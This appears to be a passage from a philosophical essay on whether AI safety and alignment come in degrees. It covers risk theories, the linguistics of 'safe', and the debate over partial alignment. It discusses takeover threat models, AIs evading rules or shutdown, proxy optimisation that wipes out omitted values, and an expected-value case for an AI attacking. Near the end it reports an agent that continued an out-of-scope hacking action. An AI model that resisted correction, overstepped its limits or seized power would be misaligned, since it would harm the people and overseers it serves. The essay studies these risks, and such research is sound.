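A defender of the degree view can say that people don't believe the odds Pritchard gives for the second bomb. Ebert and colleagues don't believe them either. They asked a bookmaker about a football result like the one in the example and got odds of 5,000 to one. If each of the three events is about that unlikely, and they are independent, the chance of an explosion is one in 125 billion. The second bomb would then be nearly 9,000 times less likely to explode than the first, so anyone who cared only about probability would prefer it.

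A fairer test uses odds that are equally believable. Suppose one factory has a single safeguard that fails one time in 14 million, another has three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 241, and long records support all these figures. The chance that all protection fails is about the same in both factories, so if the figures are right, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the second. The reply succeeds in this case, and closeness seems to add nothing.

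Now suppose that one safeguard in each factory turns out not to work. The first factory has no protection left, while the protection in the second still fails only about one time in 58,000. An analyst can also describe this advantage with probabilities, but only by asking what happens if an estimate is wrong, because the original figures for the two factories were equal. Talk of closeness is useful in such cases because it makes people ask how many separate things would have to go wrong, even when they can't say how likely each one is.

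However, closeness and normality can't replace probability. Ebert and colleagues add a third bomb, which will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 are drawn, a chance of about one in a billion. This bomb is about 80 times less likely to explode than the first, but on both accounts the two are equally risky, because in each case only a few balls have to fall a certain way.

Both accounts also imply that small risks do not accumulate. Ebert and colleagues see some merit in this, because people often reason as if they don't. Someone with a reliable car and a clear road concludes that there is little risk of being late for work, without adding the small risk of a breakdown to the small risk of a traffic delay. But if the scientist hid 14 million bombs, one for each possible set of lottery numbers, one of them would be certain to explode. The normality account implies that the risk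 of an explosion would be no higher than with a single bomb. This is a serious defect in any account of safety for a technology that millions of people use.

Ebert and colleagues conclude that two notions of risk are legitimate, one based on probability and one on normality. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, object that this leaves people not knowing which to use, and they combine probability with closeness instead. They score each possible world by its similarity to the actual one and divide each score by the total, so closer worlds count for more. In their example, five worlds score 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 3. A harm in the second and third worlds has a risk of 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.47. A harm in the fourth and fifth has a risk of 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2, although each harm happens in two worlds out of five. The resulting numbers obey the laws of probability,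 so small risks add up again.

The similarity scores are the weak point. 3:16 AM's *A landscape of tensions* reports the philosopher John Hawthorne's argument that there is no neutral notion of closeness. If closeness means similarity, for instance, too many disasters may count as close, because tiny physical changes can lead to very different outcomes. Grossi adds that Hirvelä and Paterson's method rates a bet on a die as slightly riskier just because of the number the die in fact landed on. An engineer can test how often a valve fails, but there is no comparable test of how similar a possible world is to this one.

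### Degrees of robustness

Safety in this sense can still come in degrees, but not on a single scale. It depends at least on the severity and probability of harm and the quality of the evidence. In the factory example, it also depends on the protection that remains if an estimate is wrong. A system that is better in one of these respects and no worse in the others is safer. When two systems are each better in a different respect, someone has to decide how much each respect matters.

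Suppose one ship has an estimated one-in-200,000 chance of sinking and no lifeboats. Another has an estimated one-in-20,000 chance of sinking and enough lifeboats to save four out of five people. Each carries 2,000 passengers, and everyone without a lifeboat would die if the ship sank. If the estimates are right, the first ship has 0.01 expected deaths and the second has 0.02. But if both have an overlooked flaw that sinks one ship in 1,000, the first has about 2 expected deaths and the second about 0.4. A passenger who wants the safer ship therefore has to judge how far to trust the estimates.

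The modal account can also give a yes-or-no answer. Grossi points out that "safe" in Williamson's sense isn't gradable, because the harm either happens in some close world or it doesn't. Context may affect how far away a world can be and still count as close, but that doesn't make safety a matter of degree, just as it doesn't make knowledge one. Grossi also accepts a comparative notion, on which a harm is riskier when the nearest world where it happens is closer.

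The robustness view combines the two in a similar way. An engineer can ask whether people would stay safe if a bridge's load were twice the estimate, and the answer is yes or no. But the engineer could also ask about three times the estimate, or about a wind that twists the deck. A bridge may withstand the doubled load but not the wind, so its robustness can't be a single number unless someone specifies which errors it has to survive.

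## How people use the words "safe" and "aligned"

The four views disagree about what people mean when they call a bridge safe without specifying, as an engineer might, the load and wind speed it must survive. Linguists study words like "safe" by checking which phrases containing them sound natural and what listeners infer from those phrases.

### "Almost safe" and "slightly dangerous"

Rotstein and Winter's *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* (2004) uses "safe" and "dangerous" as a leading example. People will call a road "almost safe" or "slightly dangerous", but "slightly safe" sounds odd, and so does "almost dangerous" without a context that supports it. "Clean" and "dirty" show a similar contrast, as do "healthy" and "sick". The paper calls "safe", "clean" and "healthy" total adjectives because they describe the lack of something, and "dangerous", "dirty" and "sick" partial adjectives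 because they describe its presence.

Danger can be represented on a scale that increases from left to right, with a zero point where danger begins to count in the context. A thing is safe if it lies at the zero point or to the left of it. "Almost safe" covers a short stretch just to the right, so a thing can be dangerous and almost safe at once, just as a towel can be wet but almost dry. "Dangerous" starts at the zero point or somewhere to its right. If it starts at the zero point, nothing can be almost dangerous. If it starts further right, some things are neither safe nor dangerous. Rotstein and Winter give the example of a bumpy road that isn't safe but that a careful driver could cope with.

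The zero point depends on the purpose, as it does for Lewis and Dretske. Someone getting dressed considers a cloth free of dirt if it has no visible spots, but a nurse who needs a bandage wants it sterile.

The linguist D. A. Cruse had earlier placed "clean" at a single point at the end of the scale. That would make any two clean towels equally clean, yet people say "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner." Rotstein and Winter therefore let the scale of cleanness continue past the zero point. For example, both towels might count as clean because neither has a visible stain, while the red one is further along the scale because a hotter wash left it with fewer bacteria. Likewise, two airlines can both be safe while one is safer, a combination Stoutenburg thought a limit couldn't allow.

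Rotstein and Winter predict that "dirtier" can't be used to compare two clean towels, because neither is on the scale of dirt. Said without context, "The red shirt is dirtier than the blue one" suggests that both shirts are dirty. If "dangerous" behaves like this, a developer who says that model A is safer than model B and a critic who says that B is more dangerous than A will leave the public with different impressions of the same test result. But the prediction has exceptions, since people say that flying is less dangerous than driving without meaning that flying is dangerous.

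Later in the paper, Rotstein and Winter loosen their account. They note that a door can be closed without being completely closed, so they make the zero point the standard for the "completely" form and let the plain adjective apply from a little before it. Applied to "safe", this means that a completely safe lake has none of the relevant danger, while a safe lake may have a little. It isn't clear whether "safe" works this way. Rotstein and Winter expect "slightly" to sound natural only where the plain word and its "completely" form differ in meaning, and "slightly safe" sounds odd. But "The lake is safe for swimming, though not completely safe" sounds normal.

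### A scale with a top

Most linguists who use scales agree on a simple rule for adjectives of this kind:

x is A if and only if x's degree on the scale for A meets the standard for A.

A person is tall if their height meets a standard, which is higher for basketball players than for jockeys. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), Kennedy and McNally also ask whether each adjective's scale has end points and where on the scale the standard lies. They test for end points by adding "completely" or "fully" to the adjective, since these words make sense only if the scale has an end.

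| End points of the scale | Example pair | Natural with "completely" or "fully" |
|---|---|---|
| None | tall, short | Neither |
| Bottom only | bent, straight | "Straight" |
| Top only | safe, dangerous | "Safe" |
| Both | visible, invisible | Both |

A treatment can be "completely safe" but not "completely dangerous", so safety has a maximum and danger doesn't. A glass can be half full because fullness has both a minimum and a maximum, but a rope can't be half long. "Half safe" also sounds odd, as we would expect, because safety has no minimum to measure from.

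An adjective's scale can have a top without the top being the standard for using the word. Kennedy and McNally find that adjectives whose scales have an end usually take that end as their standard. A rod is bent if it has any bend at all, and straight only if it has none. But some adjectives, such as "dry", can be used with or without that kind of standard. If the glasses on a draining board are drier than the plates, the plates aren't dry, and "The glasses are very dry" sounds strange. But one region of a country can be drier than another when both are dry, and "a very dry region" sounds normal.

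"Safe" seems to work more like "dry" in "a dry region". "Very safe" is normal English and doesn't suggest that something falls short of being safe, whereas a "very empty" restaurant still has a few diners in it. These tests most likely show that safety has an upper limit, which "completely safe" refers to, and that the standard for "safe" alone is somewhere below it. The limit view would then be right about "completely safe", and the threshold view about "safe".

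That doesn't make "safe" as flexible as "tall". In Burnett's examples, a meaning that shifts with context explains why a theatre with two spectators can count as empty, but not why "the empty one" makes no sense for the half-full containers. A fixed meaning explains the containers but not the theatre.

Burnett gives "empty" a fixed basic meaning and looser uses that ignore small differences, which also explains how one cup can be emptier than another. In Burnett's system, one person is taller than another if, in some group, the first counts as tall and the second doesn't. The fixed meaning of "empty" can't produce fine degrees this way, because the same cups count as empty in every group, so Burnett gets the degrees from the looser uses.

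The test with the two containers also works for "safe". Suppose two ladders are both dangerously wobbly, one slightly less so. You could sensibly ask for "the safer one" but not "the safe one", because the standard for "safe" doesn't drop to fit whatever is available. Similarly, a developer can call the least dangerous of several dangerous AI models safer than the rest, but calling it "the safe one" would mislead people.

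### What the comparative shows

These judgments come mostly from linguists thinking about invented sentences. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) instead studied how people use the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and their adjectives in actual writing and speech. Their data came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, according to *Risk, language and discourse*, the doctoral thesis that contains the study. They found that people often use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in the comparative, and concluded that this "speaks against" treating the words as all-or-nothing.

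Boholm and colleagues also found that "safe" has several common senses, which would make a single definition extremely difficult to give. The word can describe a child whom nothing threatens or a toy that poses no threat to anyone. They also found that numerical meanings of "risk" are rare in everyday language. This makes it harder to base the degree view on ordinary speech, since people seem to compare risks much more often than they measure them.

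The frequent use of "safer" is weaker evidence than it seems that safety is a matter of degree. "Flatter" and "emptier" are ordinary words too, and Unger's paraphrase of them can be extended to "safer". Calling one car safer than another would then mean that either the first is safe and the second isn't, or the first is closer to being safe. On that reading, one car could be safer than another even if no car were safe.

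Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, takes "safe" to mean risk-free. In *Risk Words You Can't Use* (2005), a column for industrial hygienists in *The Synergist*, he advises readers never to call anything safe, because nothing is free of risk. But he accepts "safer than something else" and even "pretty safe". If people insist on asking whether something is safe, he advises saying no and waiting until they ask how safe it is. He rejects "acceptably safe" because he thinks speakers can't decide what their listeners should accept.

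To tell the two readings apart, researchers need sentences that call two things safe but one safer than the other, such as "This car is safe, but that one is even safer." This is a contradiction on Unger's reading, which allows at most one of the cars to be safe, but not if "safe" means "safe enough". Researchers could count such sentences in a corpus and survey people about whether they make sense.

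Linguists disagree about such sentences. Rotstein and Winter accept the one about the two clean towels, but Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives* gives "This table is clean, but that one is cleaner" as an example of a contradiction. Sassoon adds that speakers disagree about "This is safe, but that is even safer", and thinks this is because words like "safe" and "clean" have more than one reading.

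A defender of the limit view could say that people who accept the sentence are speaking loosely, but that explanation is less convincing here than usual. Loose talk ignores small differences, and someone who says that the second car is even safer has just drawn attention to the difference between the cars.

Dictionary definitions seem to fit the limit view. *Perception of feeling safe perioperatively* quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's "free from danger" and Webster's "free from harm or risk". But "free from danger" is no more precise than "safe", because a reader still has to decide whether a remote risk, such as a meteorite strike, counts as a danger.

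Experts often assume that the public understands the word "safe" strictly. At a workshop described in *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications*, a participant said that technicians call something safe when the chance of harm is small enough to accept, but that "citizens understand safety as the absence of danger". This agrees with Hansson's explanation of why engineers and the public misunderstand each other. However, it is only one person's impression, and asking citizens would provide better evidence.

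In the Dutch interviews reported in *Safe‐by‐Design*, someone from industry wondered where the balance should lie "between a safe product and an affordable one". The speaker was treating safety as something a company can buy more or less of. The academics in the same study accepted that no technology can be safe in an absolute sense, a qualification they would not need if "safe" always had an absolute sense.

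### Safe in every respect

A neighbourhood can be safe from burglary and dangerous for cyclists, so a single scale from safe to dangerous can't fully describe its safety. Sassoon argues that adjectives with many dimensions have a reading on which people count the dimensions. On this reading, a neighbourhood is safe if it is safe in every respect that matters, so someone who knows that it has some big enough danger can conclude that it isn't safe without knowing what the danger is. The neighbourhood has to meet a standard for each hazard, but that standard needn't be zero, so it can still be safe if robberies occasionally happen there, provided they are rare enough.

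The word "except" helps show which words work like this. "Everyone came except Mary" makes sense, but "someone came except Mary" doesn't, because an exception needs a general claim. "Mary is healthy except for high cholesterol" is fine for the same reason, while "Mary is sick except for normal cholesterol" is odd. Sassoon collected 1,300 real examples of adjectives followed by "except", covering eight pairs of opposites. The positive adjectives mostly required every dimension to be satisfied, while the negative ones mostly required only one.

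"Safe" and "dangerous" fit this pattern, though people can call something "safe" while allowing for serious exceptions. Rotstein and Winter think that someone who calls a road "safe except for some very dangerous curves" implies that the road isn't dangerous, but a driver who has to take those curves might disagree.

The alternative is to combine all the hazards into one score, but the result depends on the method. Suppose analysts rate two chatbots for safety from 0 to 1 on ten equally important hazards. The first gets 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth, which is helping people make explosives. The second gets 0.9 on all ten. By the average, the first chatbot is slightly safer, with 0.91 against 0.90. But if the analysts multiply the ratings, so that one very low rating sharply lowers the total score, the second is safer, with 0.35 against 0.10. The second is also safer if the analysts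 count how many hazards each chatbot handles to a standard of 0.8. "Safer" could refer to any of these scores, or to a single hazard the speaker has in mind.

The list of hazards can also grow. In traditional safety engineering, it covered harm to human health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who discuss AI have extended "safety" to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They don't judge whether this is progress overall. If "safe" means safe in every respect, each addition to the list makes it harder to call a system safe and easier to call it dangerous. A chatbot whose behaviour hasn't changed could go from safe to dangerous because its assessors started counting loneliness as a harm.

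### The same tests for "aligned"

The judgments about "aligned" below come from applying the linguists' tests to a few example sentences. They are not the linguists' own findings, and a survey of speakers might overturn them.

In most of the tests, "aligned" behaves like "safe". An AI system can be called almost aligned or slightly misaligned, but "slightly aligned" sounds odd, and "almost misaligned" needs a special context. "The model is aligned except for its habit of flattering users" is fine, but "The model is misaligned except for its honesty" isn't. This suggests that "aligned" is a total adjective, so that one bad enough goal makes a system misaligned.

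"Completely" gives a less clear result, because both "completely aligned" and "completely misaligned" sound normal. Kennedy and McNally point out that such words sometimes just mean "very". Nobody can make a totally straight line straighter, but one person can be totally intrigued by bowling and another even more intrigued. "Completely misaligned" seems to work like "totally intrigued", since it makes sense to say that one system's goals are completely misaligned with ours and another's are even more misaligned.

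"Aligned" comes from a verb, and Kennedy and McNally argue that such adjectives take their scale from the event the verb describes. Cutting the grass is finished when all the grass is short, so half-cut grass isn't cut. Needing rain has no such end point, so a farmer can need rain more and more, but the rain is never "completely needed". Aligning a row of shelves is like cutting grass, because the job is done when the shelves are in line. But nobody has agreed on what would count as finishing the job of aligning an AI model, so it is much less clear that "aligned" has a maximum when it describes one. Some researchers also call a model "aligned" simply because it has been through alignment training. In that sense a model clearly either is or isn't aligned, but knowing which tells us little about how it will behave.

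Kennedy and McNally's example of half-cooked meat shows another ambiguity. The meat could be half done throughout, or half of it could be fully done and the rest raw. Similarly, a "partly aligned" system might care weakly about everything its user values, or fully about some of those things and not at all about others.

"Aligned" also leaves out more than "safe" does. A shelf is aligned with something, such as the top of a window, and two governments are aligned on something, such as trade. A full statement about an AI system would therefore look like this:

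x is aligned with y about z if and only if the match between x's goals and y's, on matters z, meets the standard.

People who just say "the model is aligned" leave listeners to guess y, z and the standard. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to arrange shifts, and the assistant keeps labour costs down, exactly as the managers want. The managers can truthfully call it aligned, while the staff, who want predictable hours, can truthfully say that it isn't. Each group has put itself in the place of y, so they don't disagree about the assistant or about whether alignment comes in degrees.

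Like "aligned", the word "safe" leaves details out, since a thing is safe for someone and from something. People usually agree that they don't want to be injured, so speakers often don't need to explain that "safe" means safe for everyone nearby. People agree much less about goals, so it is harder to call an AI "aligned" without saying whom it is aligned with.

### What usage can settle

Evidence about usage can show whether a claim will mislead the people who hear it. Suppose a survey found that nine in ten people take "this model is safe" to mean that it can't hurt anyone. A developer that knows of a one-in-1,000 chance of serious harm would then deceive most of its audience by calling the model safe, even if an engineering standard permitted the word. If most people instead took "safe" to mean "safe enough to use", the same claim could be honest, provided the risk was acceptable for that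 use. The existing evidence tends to support the second reading, but it is too limited for a developer to rely on. A developer can avoid the problem by stating which harm it means and which standard it applied.

No survey can show how large the risk is or whether people ought to accept it. People can understand "completely safe" even if nothing is completely safe, just as they can understand "perfectly round" even if no ball is perfectly round. They can also rank AI systems from less to more aligned, but the ranking doesn't show how much damage each system would do. A system just short of the top could do nearly as much damage as one at the bottom.

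## Whether a nearly aligned AI is nearly as good as an aligned one

Someone can accept that alignment comes in degrees and still think that most of those degrees are worth very little. A translation with 95% of its sentences right is nearly as useful as a perfect one. A key with five of its six notches cut correctly is also nearly right, but it doesn't open the door. Many people who disagree about AI alignment accept that an AI can be partly aligned, but dispute whether partial alignment is like the translation or the key.

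### Two curves

Whether a nearly aligned AI is nearly as good as an aligned one depends on the shape of the curve relating alignment to the value of the outcome. On a gradual curve, each improvement in alignment makes the outcome a little better, so a 95% aligned AI gives people about 95% of what they could have had. On a threshold curve, the outcome is disastrous until alignment is very high, perhaps 99%, and then improves steeply.

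The two curves differ only if people measure alignment separately from outcomes. If "95% aligned" just meant "produces 95% of the best outcome", the curve would be a straight line by definition. The horizontal axis must therefore measure something else, such as how often the AI behaves as intended in tests, or how closely its goals match its users' goals. These two measures can also give different results, since an AI that behaves well in 95% of tests might have goals that are mostly right, or goals that are quite wrong but rarely affect what it does in a test.

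Someone who believes in a threshold but doesn't know where it is has no reason to dismiss small improvements. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 90% and 100%. Raising an AI's alignment from 94% to 95% then raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 50%, although an AI at 95% would still have an even chance of causing a disaster.

### The case for a threshold

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, but add that partial alignment "is still likely to be catastrophic". They think people who really knew what they were doing could, in principle, build an AI with some tolerance for error, but they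 don't think an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time will lead to a future that is 95% good.

Their main reason is that researchers can safely study only weak AIs. The first AI powerful enough that a mistake would be permanent will differ from those in many ways, and researchers would have to account for all the important differences in advance. So a good safety record among weak AIs doesn't show that the powerful one will be safe.

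Yudkowsky doesn't expect a near miss in any case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who disputes much of the book's argument, quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says that current technology is too poor to produce one. Yudkowsky expects AIs whose goals look roughly right in training but whose favourite outcome outside it is very different from what the developers hoped for. This is separate from the claim that the threshold is high, because someone could accept that claim and still believe that developers will reach the threshold.

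In 2022 Soares, following Yudkowsky, proposed a minimum standard for calling a powerful AI "safe": the risk that its release kills over a billion people must be 50% or lower. An AI that only just met this bar could still mean more than 500 million expected deaths, and Soares wasn't recommending that anyone accept such a risk. He set the bar so low because he thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain disaster to an even chance, and that anyone who managed it could probably reduce the risk much further. He doesn't ask for proof or certainty, but the AI must be powerful enough to end the period in which AI threatens the world, since weak AIs already meet the 50% limit.

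Soares compares the problem to finding a circuit that works partly by chance and gives the right answer 51% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, an engineer could run the circuit about 13,500 times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99% of the time. But nobody can rerun an AI that has killed a billion people, and copies of the same AI would tend to fail together. His claim is better understood as a guess that a team who understood a powerful AI well enough to get the risk down to 50% would understand it well enough to go much lower. That is plausible, but no track record supports it.

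The philosopher William MacAskill objects mainly to Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, which he calls high but not extremely high. He asks how anyone can be so sure that alignment work done now will be insufficient, even with help from advanced AI. Another commenter asks instead how anyone can be so sure that it will be sufficient. Both questions are fair, but developers have more reason to answer the second, since even a 1% risk is far above the limits that Russell proposed for extinction.

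### What happens to things the measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a related claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a simplified model in which people care about several features of the world but give a machine a measure that includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

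The figures below show what could happen if the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no feature can fall below zero.

| | Start | Part-way | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Content diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Measure the system maximises | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Total value to the designers | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

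Partway through, the total is 20, the highest possible in this world. If the designers tested the system then, they would find nothing wrong with it. By the end, the total is lower than it was before they switched the system on, although the measure has risen throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum. If well-being, for example, were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the attention this frees to raise revenue. That would increase the measure, so the system would not yet have settled.

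The loss in the table is mild because the minimum is zero. A recommendation system can do worse than neglect a community, though, for example by making its members hate each other. The main theorem says that if even one omitted feature can fall far enough, the system will eventually push the total value below any level anyone cares to name. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each feature, and the features compete for limited resources.
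- The measure omits at least one feature and never changes.
- The system pushes the measure as high as it can go, however long that takes.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to outweigh the gains in the others.
- Extreme trade-offs are never worthwhile, so changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad.

If any of these assumptions fails, the disaster may not happen. For example, if the system has to leave the omitted features as they are, and the measure values the other features as people do, every rise in the measure is a real gain. People can also keep revising the measure to cover whatever they currently need most, which at the start of the example is revenue and engagement. If the designers stop the system when all four features reach 5, they get the best possible result from an incomplete measure. For this to work, the system mustn't waste resources,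 change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing the measure.

### When a small error leads to the worst result

An AI can also go badly wrong with a measure that leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes AIs that confuse things people enjoy with things people do as a means to something else.

The following example has the same structure as theirs. A woman loves day trips, which are worth 100 points each to her. Before each trip she has to spend a dull day packing, worth minus 1 point, and after it she spends an average of 98 days at home, worth 0 points, before she can pack again. Regular trips therefore give her 99 points every 100 days. Her AI assistant gets all this right except that it thinks she enjoys packing, and gives a day of it 5 points. It calculates that trips yield 105 points every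 100 days, while packing every day yields 500, so it keeps her packing forever. Her real score is minus 1 every day, and no plan could give her a worse result.

An AI could easily make this mistake by watching her. She chooses to pack because of the coming trip, but common ways of learning from people's choices assume that people choose what they like at the time. Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for a model with three states like the ones in this example. They expect similar trouble in realistic settings where the best things can't happen often but unpleasant steps towards them can be repeated at will.

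### The case for tolerance

How much damage an error does depends on its kind as well as its size. Suppose the recommendation system's measure includes all four features, but gives 10% too much weight to revenue and engagement and 10% too little to diversity and well-being. The system will then reach about 5.5 on each of the first two and 4.5 on each of the others. The total is 19.9 out of a possible 20, so a 10% error in the weights reduces the value by about half a percent, compared with 29% for leaving out two features.

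Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point about human values in general. Yudkowsky called value fragile because leaving out a single part could ruin the future. For example, an AI with no concept of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but AIs trained on photographs rarely leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, but an AI that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

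Grace also points out that people's values differ. If an AI's values fall within the human range, a future it controls should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other person. That could still be a great loss to someone who thinks most other people would waste the future, but then the problem isn't specific to AI. Grace concludes that an AI's values needn't match ours exactly, and that nobody knows how close they have to be.

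The comparison with faces has a weakness. An image generator produces ordinary faces and doesn't search for the most face-like image possible, but people who worry about fragile values are thinking of AIs that search for extremes. Values that agree about ordinary cases can disagree about extreme ones. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Both would give a painkiller to someone with a headache. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. The 10% error in the weights does little damage only because it is still 10% when the system reaches its final state.

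Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a worthless future if an AI pursues them hard enough. He responds that developers should avoid building such AIs and instead build ones that follow instructions safely, which includes not resisting being switched off and not trying to take over. Yudkowsky calls these AIs "corrigible" and contrasts them with a "sovereign", an AI with goals so good that people could let it run the future even if they couldn't stop it.

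Carlsmith thinks that a corrigible AI can have stranger motives than a sovereign and still be safe. He compares two tasks, recognising cats in new photographs and producing the most cat-like image possible. An AI with a slightly odd idea of cats can do well at the first, because its idea and ours agree on most cats. In the second, it searches for whatever best fits its own idea, so the oddity could determine the result. Refusing to take over is more like the first task, because the AI only has to recognise and reject forbidden actions, whereas a sovereign would have to find the best possible future.

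He illustrates this with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. In every situation it actually meets, such an AI might still refuse to deceive people. Honest people also disagree about a few far-fetched cases, and others normally trust them anyway.

An AI would still have to refuse forbidden actions very reliably, because small risks add up. An AI that correctly rejects 99.9% of its chances to do something disastrous will probably take at least one if it gets 1,000 independent chances. Carlsmith agrees that AIs that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than image models. He also concedes that some AIs will need long-term goals, such as making money for a company over ten years, and that such goals give an AI reason to get around any rule that interferes with them. An AI that won't lie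 may find a way to take over without lying. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when enough is at stake, while one that gives it too much may be too cautious to be useful. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives, and wants to use less powerful ones to find an alternative.

The researcher Matthew Barnett also proposes a lower standard, arguing that an AI could be safe to live with without sharing people's values. A company could hire an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and the AI could spend its wages on paperclips, so both would gain without sharing any goals. Barnett thinks that laws, trade and the danger of a failed rebellion could keep the peace between people and much more intelligent AIs.

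His argument works only if the AI is better off trading than fighting. Suppose that trade is worth 10 units to the AI, and that seizing everything would be worth 1,000 units but has only a 0.5% chance of success and yields nothing if it fails. Fighting is then worth 5 units on average, so the AI trades. If its chance of success rises to 2%, fighting is worth 20 units, and it attacks. The AI's values are the same in both cases, so we could not have predicted the attack by measuring how closely they matched ours.

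### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

All these arguments treat the value of the outcome as a single quantity. LaCroix (2026) disagrees in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, because different people want different things from the same system. He thinks people should ask whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices, instead of asking whether it is aligned.

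His main example is predictive policing. To reduce crime, a police force uses a program to decide where to send officers. The program can't observe future crimes, so it learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have already been looking. It sends more officers to heavily policed areas, where they make more arrests, and it counts those arrests as confirmation of its predictions. People in other areas may think the program works well, while residents of the heavily policed areas suffer from it and have the least power to correct it. The program could therefore be above the threshold for one group and below it for another.

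LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources: the goal people give the system, what they can find out about it, and whose interests count. Progress on one can make another worse. For example, a more accurate goal may require more complicated training, which makes the system harder to inspect. LaCroix concludes that alignment is always partial and always relative to someone, and that complete alignment for everyone is incoherent for a complex enough system. He predicts that the problem will get harder as systems do more things for more kinds of people.

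He also argues that nobody can measure degrees of alignment for complex goals, even in principle. Measuring the gap between a system's goal and the real one would require an exact statement of the real goal, and anyone who had that could give it to the system.

This argument seems too strong. People can often measure something they can't use to steer a system, because the measurement is slow or expensive. A hospital can find out after ten years whether patients did well on a treatment that an AI recommended, but the AI can't wait ten years before recommending it. People can also detect a failure without fully defining success, as when residents show that the police keep stopping innocent people. LaCroix's argument works better against the idea of a single score covering everything that everyone values. The argument also makes the curves harder to draw, because their horizontal axis would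 need that kind of score.

### Does a ranking need an ideal?

One AI may be more aligned than another even if complete alignment is incoherent and there is no ideal for either to be closer to. Political philosophers have had a similar debate about justice. John Rawls thought that a theory of justice should begin by working out what a perfectly just society would be like. Amartya Sen and others think that people can compare real societies and remove obvious injustices without doing this. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that AI developers already work in Sen's way. In a common method, people look at two answers from a model and choose the better or less harmful one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to produce answers that the second rates highly. Nobody has to describe a perfect answer.

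Having an ideal can even mislead people, because a step towards it may make things worse. Pattison gives the example of a perfectly just society in which everyone is completely honest and open. Such a society might not need privacy laws, but abolishing them in a real country would expose people to abuse. Similarly, a perfectly aligned AI wouldn't need an off switch, so removing the switch from a real AI would make it more like the ideal but also more dangerous.

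Pattison also asks why anyone needs the ideal. If people choose it because it best realises values such as honesty and avoiding harm, they can use those values to compare two AIs directly.

These are good reasons to think that people can rank AIs without an ideal to compare them with. But as with the bridge and the minefield, the better of two AIs may still not be good enough, and on a threshold curve both could be disastrous. People therefore also need a minimum standard, which they can set without describing a perfect AI. For example, they can require an AI to accept being switched off in every test, much as a driving examiner can fail someone for running a red light without knowing what a perfect driver would be like.

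A measure learned from people's comparisons can also be incomplete, because the model that predicts their choices can omit or misrepresent what they care about. In Marklund and colleagues' analysis, the confusion between means and ends arises from a standard way of learning from pairwise choices. Pattison is right that developers can make progress without an ideal, but his examples don't show that the progress will continue when a powerful AI optimizes the learned measure to an extreme. He also allows that ideals may become useful again for long-term planning.

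### What the answer depends on

The arguments for a threshold are strongest for an AI that optimises very hard, has a lot of power, and acts where nobody can correct it. The arguments for tolerance rely on the AI lacking at least one of these properties.

Grace describes AIs that promote a goal without searching for every possible way to achieve it, such as an AI that runs a shop competently but never thinks of taking over the suppliers. She thinks many buyers would prefer such AIs because they are more predictable. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that whether advanced AIs will be like this depends on how they are developed. An AI that rapidly rewrites itself will probably become a strict maximiser. But if less single-minded AIs gradually build their successors in a competitive economy, demand for trustworthy products may favour successors like them.

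Soon after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Carlsmith wrote that models mostly followed instructions, even in situations unlike their training. When they misbehaved, he said, they were usually pursuing a recognisable goal, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He knew of no especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, though some models' written reasoning in tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI struck him as creepy and alien.

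The hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face fits this description, since the agents were trying to complete a task. But it counts against Carlsmith's comparison with recognising cats. The agent that suggested continuing had correctly classified the attack as out of scope, but gave the rule too little weight.

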